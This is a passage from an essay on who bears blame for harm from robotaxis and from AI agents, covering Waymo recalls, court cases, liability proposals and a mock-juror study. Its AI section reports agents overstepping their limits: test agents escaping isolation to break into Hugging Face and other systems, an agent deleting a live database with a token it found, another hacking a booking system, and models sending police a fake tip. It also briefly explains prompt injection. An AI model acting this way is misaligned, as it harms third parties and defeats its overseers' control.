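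Nobody can yet say much about whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would be barely enough to show a statistical difference. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, though Waymo did not necessarily cause those deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died.

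Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, and federal rules do not require it, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Companies can also redact their crash descriptions, and have blacked out some entirely. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports and prohibit these redactions. Their method, in which three people read every description, will not work once there are many more robotaxis.

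### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo started driving passengers on freeways after the period that IIHS studied. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. In June the company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because the software could fail to recognize closed lanes and ramps, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

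The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, when Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day another Waymo used the shoulder to try to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. No one was hurt in these incidents, but on November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

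Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed lanes, and Waymo's remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signaled them to, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also opened a federal investigation after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, much as Ben stepped out between parked cars, and that the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. The NTSB would almost certainly not have investigated if a human driver had hit the child at that speed.

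### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone at the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her examples, such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner, human operators took much of the blame even though they had limited control over what the machines did.

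| Case | Criminal charges | Money for victims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, 2018 | Safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment | Uber settled |
| Cruise, 2023 | Company admitted filing a false report | Cruise settled |
| Tesla, 2019 crash | No homicide charge | Driver settled; jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million |
| Waymo, 2026 freeway incidents | None | Nobody was hurt |

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits the criminal side of the Uber case well. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although she had no say in how the car was designed to brake. But a person in that position can still be at fault, and the NTSB had good reason to put her inattention first among the causes. The outcome is unfair because the people who increased the risk of a fatal lapse were not held responsible at all.

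The idea fits the Tesla case only partly. Tesla tried to place all the blame on McGee, but the jury assigned him two-thirds of it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there was no basis for punishing the company when the driver was primarily responsible. That does not follow, because a company can behave badly enough to deserve punishment even if someone else behaved worse. But in a case from Gardena, California, no jury divided the blame. A Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway, ran a red light and killed two people there in December 2019. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Riad, with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. Riad got probation in 2023.

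Sometimes the person behind the wheel is to blame. After a Tesla crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Investigators need the car's data to distinguish cases like this from those where the driver is blamed unfairly, and the manufacturer usually controls that data.

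The Cruise case is an exception. Cruise's executives drew attention to the hit-and-run driver, an obvious person to blame, but people blamed the company anyway once they learned that its car had dragged the pedestrian. No one was in the driver's seat, so Cruise had no employee like Vasquez to take the blame.

Some legal scholars worry about the opposite problem, a *responsibility gap* in which nobody answers for the harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's autonomy can shield its user, deployer and developer alike, because none of them intended or foresaw what it did. This gap has been small for robotaxis, at least for financial liability, because one company usually builds the software, owns the cars and runs the service, so victims know whom to sue. With an AI agent, different companies often fill these roles, and a user who approved some of the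 agent's actions could be held responsible, as Vasquez was.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and California's traffic notices

Britain has tried to settle who answers for crashes before driverless cars become common. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorize a car as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", with offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user still has to insure the car and take over after a valid request from the system. If the car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

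The Act's safety standard is a "careful and competent" human driver, which is stricter than the average driver and almost the same test that British courts apply to people accused of careless driving. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold important safety information from the government, which is roughly what Cruise did, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the car's insurer to pay victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible.

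This law would probably not have protected McGee if it had applied in Key Largo, because Autopilot requires a driver to pay attention and so would not count as self-driving. The Act prevents people from being unfairly blamed when the law allowed them to stop watching the road, but it does much less for people who are supposed to supervise a system and stop paying attention because it works well. Most of the Act is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring in the full system in the second half of 2027.

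Police in California could not give a traffic ticket to a car without a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and had to let it go. Since July 2026, police have been able to send Waymo a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must report to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, but a pattern of notices can give the DMV a reason to restrict the whole fleet, which would matter much more to Waymo than a $200 fine.

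### Abraham and Rabin's plan for manufacturers to pay

Victims of automated cars still generally have to prove negligence or a defect, which can mean paying experts to examine millions of lines of code. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed an alternative in a 2019 article that Ellen Bublick reviewed for Jotwell. Once highly automated vehicles make up 25% of all vehicles, their manufacturers would pay into a fund that compensates everyone injured in the vehicles' operation, whether or not they can show that anything was wrong with the car.

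Abraham and Rabin call this *manufacturer enterprise responsibility*. They argue that it puts the cost on the company best able to prevent crashes and makes compensation more predictable. Until then, they would keep the present rules, because most crashes would still involve ordinary drivers.

Bublick's main objection is that a crash can have several causes. Weather, road design and other vehicles will still contribute to crashes when software does the driving, so someone would have to decide which injuries to attribute to the automated car. In the Cruise case, for example, the fund would have to decide whether to pay for the injuries from the first impact, which a human driver caused. Such cases are common, since Waymo was not the main contributor to most of the crashes in the IIHS study.

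Calo (2019), in *Commuting to Mars*, called the plan sensible for the way people use cars now but doubted that they would keep using them that way. He expected technology companies to own and run fleets of automated cars, as Waymo now does, rather than individuals to own them. He also thought that Congress should not impose a single national scheme that stops states and courts from experimenting. The plan's 25% threshold is still very far away, because a quarter of American vehicles is about 70 million and Waymo has fewer than 5,000.

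Calo also noticed that the argument for the plan extends well beyond cars. Abraham and Rabin think courts and regulators lack the expertise to judge one company's algorithms against another's. If so, they also lack the expertise to compare the algorithms in surgical robots or delivery drones, and it is hard to see why only car companies should have to pay without proof of a defect.

The plan would raise the price of automated cars, even if they are safer, but not the price of human-driven cars. Abraham and Rabin suggest government subsidies to offset this. The Cato Institute article mentioned earlier proposes making carmakers pay for the economic losses from crashes of *all* new cars, whether a person or a computer is driving. The safest cars would then carry the smallest extra cost. But because only new cars would carry it, some people would keep their older, more dangerous cars for longer.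 Victims would also probably get nothing for pain and suffering.

As a simpler first step, states could make robotaxi companies strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists, much as Germany does with the keeper of any car. They could do this without waiting until there are 70 million automated cars. The companies can afford it, and if Waymo's safety figures are right, it would not cost them much.

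### Whether automated cars face a stricter standard

Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state highway safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he complains that people expect automated vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting" more than 36,000 deaths a year from human driving.

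Regulators and the public are stricter with robotaxi companies than with drivers. California took Waymo off its freeways over incidents that injured nobody, while many drivers who kill a pedestrian face no charge. Robotaxi companies also pay more. Cruise's reported settlement, for example, was hundreds of times the minimum insurance that a California driver must carry. But prosecutors have been just as lenient with the people who build automated cars as with ordinary drivers. In these cases, they charged Vasquez, who was supervising Uber's car, with homicide, but brought no such charge against anyone who designed the systems or ran the companies.

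Part of the difference is reasonable. One human driver entering a construction zone reveals little about how other people drive. All of Waymo's cars run closely related software, so the same mistake can recur across thousands of cars until engineers fix it. That makes a Waymo error more like the Cobalt's ignition switch than like Ana's glance at the radio. Regulators already order recalls for defects that have not yet hurt anyone. The DMV also acted only after Waymo's first fix had failed.

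Whether this strictness leads to more deaths depends mainly on how much it delays the technology. Waymo still drives so little that restricting it today can directly cause very few deaths, but a long delay could cause far more. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, estimated in 2017 that allowing automated cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over several decades. Their estimate assumes that the cars spread widely and keep improving.

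Public trust in the companies also matters. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programs. Strict reporting rules could speed up the technology's progress overall if they prevent another company from hiding a crash as Cruise did. The rules are also cheap to follow, because the companies already have the data.

Banning any service that ever injured someone would do much more harm, because people would go back to driving themselves and have more crashes. California has not imposed such a ban on Waymo, which can still carry passengers on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest.

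## AI agents and chatbots in 2025 and 2026: who has been blamed for the harm

Unlike a robotaxi, an AI agent or chatbot often involves several companies and a customer, who can all blame one another. But the best-known incident of 2026 had no customer, because OpenAI was testing its own models.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (City & State PA, 2026). Hundreds of agents running on the test models took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in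 only days later, from Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since told the Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, writes that they reached the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites, and employee records with names, birth dates and addresses, among other places. Agents also got administrator access to the system where OpenAI keeps its passwords. California wrote its complaint to win a case, but OpenAI itself reported the figure of more than 80 and the late discovery, so the basic facts are probably right.

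Other developers had similar incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026).

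Officials blamed OpenAI from the start. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told it to preserve its records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

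California filed its own suit on November 16. It accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how safely it tested its models and of creating a *public nuisance*, which means unreasonably interfering with a right shared by the whole public. The California Attorney General's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), makes what economists would call an externality argument: "The public should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab faces. The other companies' disclosures partly support this, but a shared problem wouldn't excuse OpenAI, just as a driver isn't excused for speeding because others were speeding too.

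These cases are all civil, and no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over the break-ins. The lawsuits would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses. LASST wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California wants a similar order, plus the profits OpenAI made by breaking the law and fines of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the fines would come to $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But the fines are for misleading the public, and if the court instead counted each misled user as a violation, a million users would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

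It is harder to tell what OpenAI has fixed. The company says it has published a technical report since the attack. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Federal investigators were able to reconstruct what Uber's software did, but outsiders will struggle to do the same for an AI agent if developers hand over so little.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

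In late April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it had a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem without asking anyone. In an unrelated file, it found a token, a kind of password, for the company's cloud provider, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

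At least four companies could have prevented the deletion. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Cursor could have made its agent ask before deleting anything. Anthropic had trained a model that guessed when it should have stopped. The cloud provider had accepted a command to delete a live database without further checks. Each could plausibly blame the other three, which would have been harder for any of the robotaxi companies.

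PocketOS was both the user and the victim, so if it sued, its own carelessness would probably reduce its damages. Software contracts also often limit what the supplier owes for lost data, which leaves much of the loss with the customer. Accidentally deleting a database isn't ordinarily a crime, so prosecution was unlikely.

But the causes are much easier to fix than those of most car crashes. PocketOS could keep its backups somewhere else and give each token only the permissions it needs, and the suppliers could require a person to confirm any large deletion.

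### Chatbots and the "misuse" defense

Lawsuits over chatbots show how companies defend themselves when there is a user to blame, although a chatbot that only talks to people is not an AI agent. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case and let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families for undisclosed sums, so no jury decided who was to blame.

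Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months before he killed himself. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. In its formal answer to the lawsuit that November, it blamed the death at least partly on Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms of use barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

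General Motors made a similar argument in *Larsen* and lost, because a carmaker could foresee crashes even if they were not part of a car's intended use. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could foresee that some unhappy teenagers would confide in ChatGPT, whatever the terms of use said. The 100 warnings suggest that a safeguard was working, but also that the software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

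"Misuse" is sometimes a fair description. A person who spends hours tricking a chatbot into helping with a fraud resembles the Texas driver who pressed a Tesla's accelerator to the floor. Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is also harder than proving that a steering column fractured a skull, because suicide usually has several causes. Comparative negligence lets a jury account for the user's fault and for other causes without excusing the company altogether.

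States have also sued over chatbots. Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, reports that Florida accuses the company of knowingly releasing and aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Florida also named Altman as a defendant, whereas prosecutors in the General Motors ignition switch case charged no individuals.

In Germany, Google's AI-generated search summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Google tried to leave some of the responsibility with users by arguing that they could check the summaries themselves. In June 2026, a Munich court rejected this argument and held Google liable because the summaries, unlike ordinary search results, were its own words, as Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) explains.

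The court was right to reject Google's argument. People read a summary to avoid reading the sources, so Google can expect that most won't check it. Uber made a similar mistake when it relied on Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road. The publishers also had no control over whether readers checked. But a company that has to pay for every false sentence may withdraw summaries that are useful and mostly accurate, which is a reason to limit damages. Google plans to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), so the ruling may not last.

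### The word "rogue"

The New York Times wrote in its headline about the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI's models "Went Rogue" (cited in a footnote to EPIC's *FTC AI Policy Statement Comment*, 2026). In its complaint, California dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Brinsa also objects to the word "rogue" in the PocketOS case, because it describes an alarming event without explaining how the software got the power to cause it.

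However, people who want to blame the company also use the word "rogue". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST accuses OpenAI of failing to control hundreds of rogue agents that it knew were running amok. Calling an agent "rogue" can make its owner look worse, just as a man is more to blame for letting his dog loose if he knows it bites. In the German experiment on crash reports, added facts shifted blame much more than wording did, so what OpenAI knew before July will probably matter more than what people call its agents.

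Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also rejects the idea that agents act independently. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson sees humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. At an event in September 2026, Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks, "what do we do about the tool?" The FTC has reportedly opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that tests AI models for safety.

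This differs in emphasis from Ferguson's position two years earlier but is compatible with it. He had opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, and under his leadership the agency later canceled the settlement. He objected to punishing Rytr for what its customers might do, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

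His comparison with a tool works well for an agent that carries out a harmful instruction, but less well for one that does something nobody asked for. No one told the agent at PocketOS to delete the live database, and an ordinary tool doesn't act on its own. Calling the agent a tool rules out blaming the software, but someone still has to decide which of the companies behind it was careless.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on this law against OpenAI. The law removes one defense, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

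### How mock jurors divided the blame

If jurors blame the machine, someone else has to take over its share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested who that would be by asking 199 Americans, recruited online, to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits.

The researchers first taught participants that a party is legally at fault if it took less than reasonable care, the harm probably would not have happened otherwise, and the harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four cases, producing 398 sets of answers. In every case, the victim had lost $100,000 and was suing both the person who used the AI and the company that developed and deployed it.

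| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with AI and other software and shared the recordings. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid a ransom. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet and a friend's advice to fast. He ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor, and the fasting put him in hospital. | 9.5% |
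| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an agent to fix his slow website. It deleted his neighbor's business records from the server they shared. | 37.1% |

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the quality checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case, mostly where it had directly contributed to the harm. One participant in the data-loss case gave the AI 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

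How much fault participants assigned to the AI was at most weakly related to how much they thought the AI systems they use can plan or feel (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero). This is some evidence against Ferguson's worry that humanlike language shifts the blame, although the experiment did not vary the language.

In the second phase, the researchers told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had first given the same answer in the leaked-manuscript case: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. In the second phase, they each handled the AI's 15% differently. The last column of the table shows what the author would collect if each defendant owed only its own share and the editor had no money.

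| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Author collects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

P167 gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. P099 increased everyone's share in proportion. P033 cut the deployer's share and more than doubled the victim's.

Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it moves from the AI to the victim or the user, and they measure this in two ways. If the deployer should take all of the AI's share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73%. It went to the user alone in 31 of them, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, as P099's did, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (The proportional measure leaves out two answers that had given the AI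 all the fault.)

The 73% figure depends on the view that a deployer should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer generally answers for an employee's mistakes at work. That view is reasonable in the data-loss case but less so in the kidnapping case, where nobody could show that the scammer had used the AI recording rather than one of the others. The 27% figure is therefore better evidence that people shift blame unfairly. But only a quarter of all answers had blamed the AI, so the 26 answers behind that figure are about 7% of the total, and the victim's share grew more than proportionally in only about 3% of the total. Few victims would lose money this way, but a victim with a juror like P033 could lose a lot.

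The experiment also can't show that removing the AI caused all of these changes. No one divided the fault twice with the AI on the list both times, so some participants might have changed their answers anyway.

The third phase tested whether jurors bend their findings to get a victim paid. Some participants learned a rule under which one percentage point of fault can make a large difference to the money owed, such as contributory negligence or *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any defendant who is at least partly at fault. Others learned only rules that divide the loss in proportion to fault. Everyone then assigned fault again while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

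Participants crossed a cliff in only 10 of 258 answers under the cliff rules, compared with 3 of 131 answers from participants who had not learned those rules. None of the four cliff rules had a statistically significant effect alone, but together they increased the share of answers on the victim's side of the cliff by 3.9 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 7.6). Participants who crossed and explained why usually gave a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money. One participant lowered a man's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to be paid, but gave almost the same reasons as before.

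These participants seem to have bent their findings much less than juries reportedly did to help pedestrians in the early 1920s, but the test was weak. The survey reminded participants of their earlier answers, which probably discouraged them from changing their minds. For contributory negligence, fewer than a quarter of the answers started close enough to the rule's all-or-nothing cutoff for a small change to matter.

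The participants also differed from a real jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they worked alone from one-paragraph descriptions, without lawyers or witnesses. Nobody died in any of the cases. Because one company had both developed and deployed each AI system, the study can't show how jurors would divide the blame between Cursor and Anthropic. Every case also had a user and a careless or unlucky victim, so the study reveals little about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which involved no outside user.

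### Acts that would be crimes if a person did them

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026) relays his warning from Bloomberg in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

Suppose an employee of a software company deliberately breaks into another firm's database to finish a task faster. He has committed a crime, and his employer may also have to pay, because employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. If the company's AI agent breaks in instead, a court can't convict the agent or order it to pay, because it is not a person. The engineer who started the agent never meant it to break in, so she has not violated the main federal hacking law, the Computer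 Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. Without a guilty employee, the employer is not liable for an employee's wrong either.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made a similar point to a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026. He agrees that agents do not act independently of the people who create them, but he thinks civil and criminal hacking laws are badly suited to holding those people liable.

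The database's owner could still sue for negligence, which does not require intent. That claim would fail if the company had taken reasonable care. It could also fail because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, with no injury or property damage. So Weil is right that some victims could have no one to sue, but many others could still bring a claim.

The gap is narrower when an agent kills someone, because criminally negligent homicide does not require intent, though a rule like New York's in *Boutin* would still protect many engineers. Hacking, fraud and blackmail laws generally require intent, so even gross carelessness is not enough for a conviction.

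The gap may also shrink as incidents accumulate. California's computer crime law covers anyone who "knowingly" causes unauthorized access. A developer can say it was surprised the first time its agents escaped, but that will be much harder to argue after 80 escapes. California already alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Still, a court may require that the developer knew an agent would break into a particular company, not just that one might escape.

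A rule that depends on what a company knew gives the company a reason not to find out. An AI developer could keep fewer logs of what its agents do, much as employees at General Motors avoided writing down safety problems.

The Trump administration is relying on liability to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. But that works only if the law makes them liable. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Members of Congress have drafted bills to make developers liable in more cases.

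## Whether harm by AI agents will come to be tolerated as crashes were

The table applies the five questions about normalization to three kinds of harm by cars and to harm by AI agents.

| | Ordinary crashes | Cars with defects | Automated cars | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What do people call it? | "Accident" or "crash" | "Defect" | "Crash" or "hazard" | "Incident", "attack" or "rogue AI" |
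| Whom do they blame? | The driver or the pedestrian | The carmaker, once someone exposes the defect | The company, and sometimes the person supervising the car | Mostly the company |
| Does a prosecutor charge anyone? | Seldom, if the driver was sober | Rarely | Uber's safety driver, and Cruise over a false report | Apparently nobody so far |
| Who pays? | An insurer, often no more than $25,000 | The carmaker, sometimes hundreds of millions of dollars | The company, often millions of dollars | Mostly the victims so far |
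| Does anyone find and fix the cause? | Yes for people in cars, less so for pedestrians | Yes, but sometimes years late | Yes, through federal investigations and recalls | Mostly the companies themselves |

People already blame the companies behind AI agents more readily than they blame ordinary drivers. But victims have mostly borne their own losses, and outsiders know little about what caused the harm. Even if people stay angry, victims could therefore go uncompensated and the causes could go unfixed.

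### How the conditions compare

Americans owned about 8 million cars in 1920 and 23 million in 1929, so more jurors and legislators could imagine being the driver who hit someone. AI is spreading quickly too. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used it, though only 23% used it regularly. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Many people would sympathize with him, because he asked for something ordinary. Far fewer would see themselves in OpenAI's position after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Mass use will probably make people more lenient towards users than towards developers.

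Road deaths are also scattered. About 100 Americans die on the roads each day, mostly one at a time, and few of these deaths make national news. Harm by AI agents could be scattered too, or it could hit many people at once. If people gave an agent 10 million tasks a day and it destroyed something valuable in one of every 100,000, it would harm 100 people a day who had little in common. If a faulty update raised the rate to one in 1,000, the same mistake would harm 10,000 people in a day.

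So far most incidents have been small. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reports that a nonprofit database had collected more than 1,200 incidents and near misses since November 2020, but these involve all kinds of AI, not just agents. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (2025) argued that AI had not yet had a disaster public enough to force people to rethink safety standards. The Hugging Face attack has since led to lawsuits, but it killed nobody.

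Most drivers could never pay for a death, whereas the largest AI developers could pay for thousands. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, points out that a few giant companies dominate the industry. But the defendant could also be a small business running an agent on a free, downloaded model. If the agent ruins another company, the business may be as unable to pay the damages as most drivers are after a death. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their policies.

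In the 1920s a crash left little evidence besides what the survivors said, and this made it easier for the car industry's news service to decide who was at fault. An agent can log every command it runs, so its mistakes should be easier to reconstruct than Dana's collision at the traffic light, but the company usually controls the logs. Missing records don't always defeat a claim. Anat Lior told Axios that if an automated car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) also disputes the claim that AI is too unpredictable for victims to prove causation. As with the red light, it is obvious that something went wrong when an agent deletes a database, but a wrongly refused insurance claim is harder to recognize.

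Such victims may never find one another. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that allegedly led the insurer UnitedHealth to deny care that elderly patients needed. The patients' families say that the tool was wrong 90% of the time and that UnitedHealth counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The 90% comes from denials that patients appealed, so the error rate for all denials is probably lower. UnitedHealth says people made the decisions and used the tool only as a guide. nH Predict was a predictive tool, not an agent, but an agent that handled claims could do similar harm. Bereaved parents organized against dangerous drivers in the 1920s and drunk drivers in the 1980s, and parents have led the lawsuits over chatbots, but people who lose files or money are less likely to build a movement.

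People so far depend less on AI agents than they came to depend on cars. Many Americans can't get to work without driving, while most businesses could still manage without agents. But investors and governments already have a lot at stake. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) calls AI an engine of American growth and reports that four technology companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion. Politicians may therefore want to protect the industry before most voters depend on it.

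The law is responding faster than it did to cars. Massachusetts first required car insurance 19 years after Ford began selling the Model T, and the first federal safety standards followed 41 years later. State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. This came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. But agents are spreading faster than cars did, and Europe has partly retreated. AIhub reports that the EU withdrew its AI Liability Directive and that meaningful enforcement of its AI Act has been delayed until 2027 or 2028. A separate EU directive, due to apply from December 2026, makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective software.

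### Why people may get used to it

Public anger at cars faded within a decade, as more people bought them and the industry promoted its own explanation of crashes. Something similar could happen with agents. A shop owner who relies on an agent for her bookkeeping will not want agents banned just because one deleted a stranger's contract.

AI companies can also lobby and blame users. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) cites reports that OpenAI tried to water down European rules. Killoran and Park cite a February 2026 news report that an AI coding tool had caused outages at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon said both incidents were user error. That may be true, but the term "user error" could shift blame for harm by agents onto users, as "jaywalking" shifted blame for crashes onto pedestrians, especially if only the companies have the logs.

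People who work with agents may get used to the danger before the public does. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it for organizations that ignore a safety rule, get away with it, and come to regard ignoring it as normal. He applies it to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an AI system that reads it. Willison wonders whether anyone will care until an attack causes a large, public loss. Ordinary users can also get used to the danger, since someone who has approved an agent's last 500 actions without trouble probably won't read the next one carefully.

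### Why they may not

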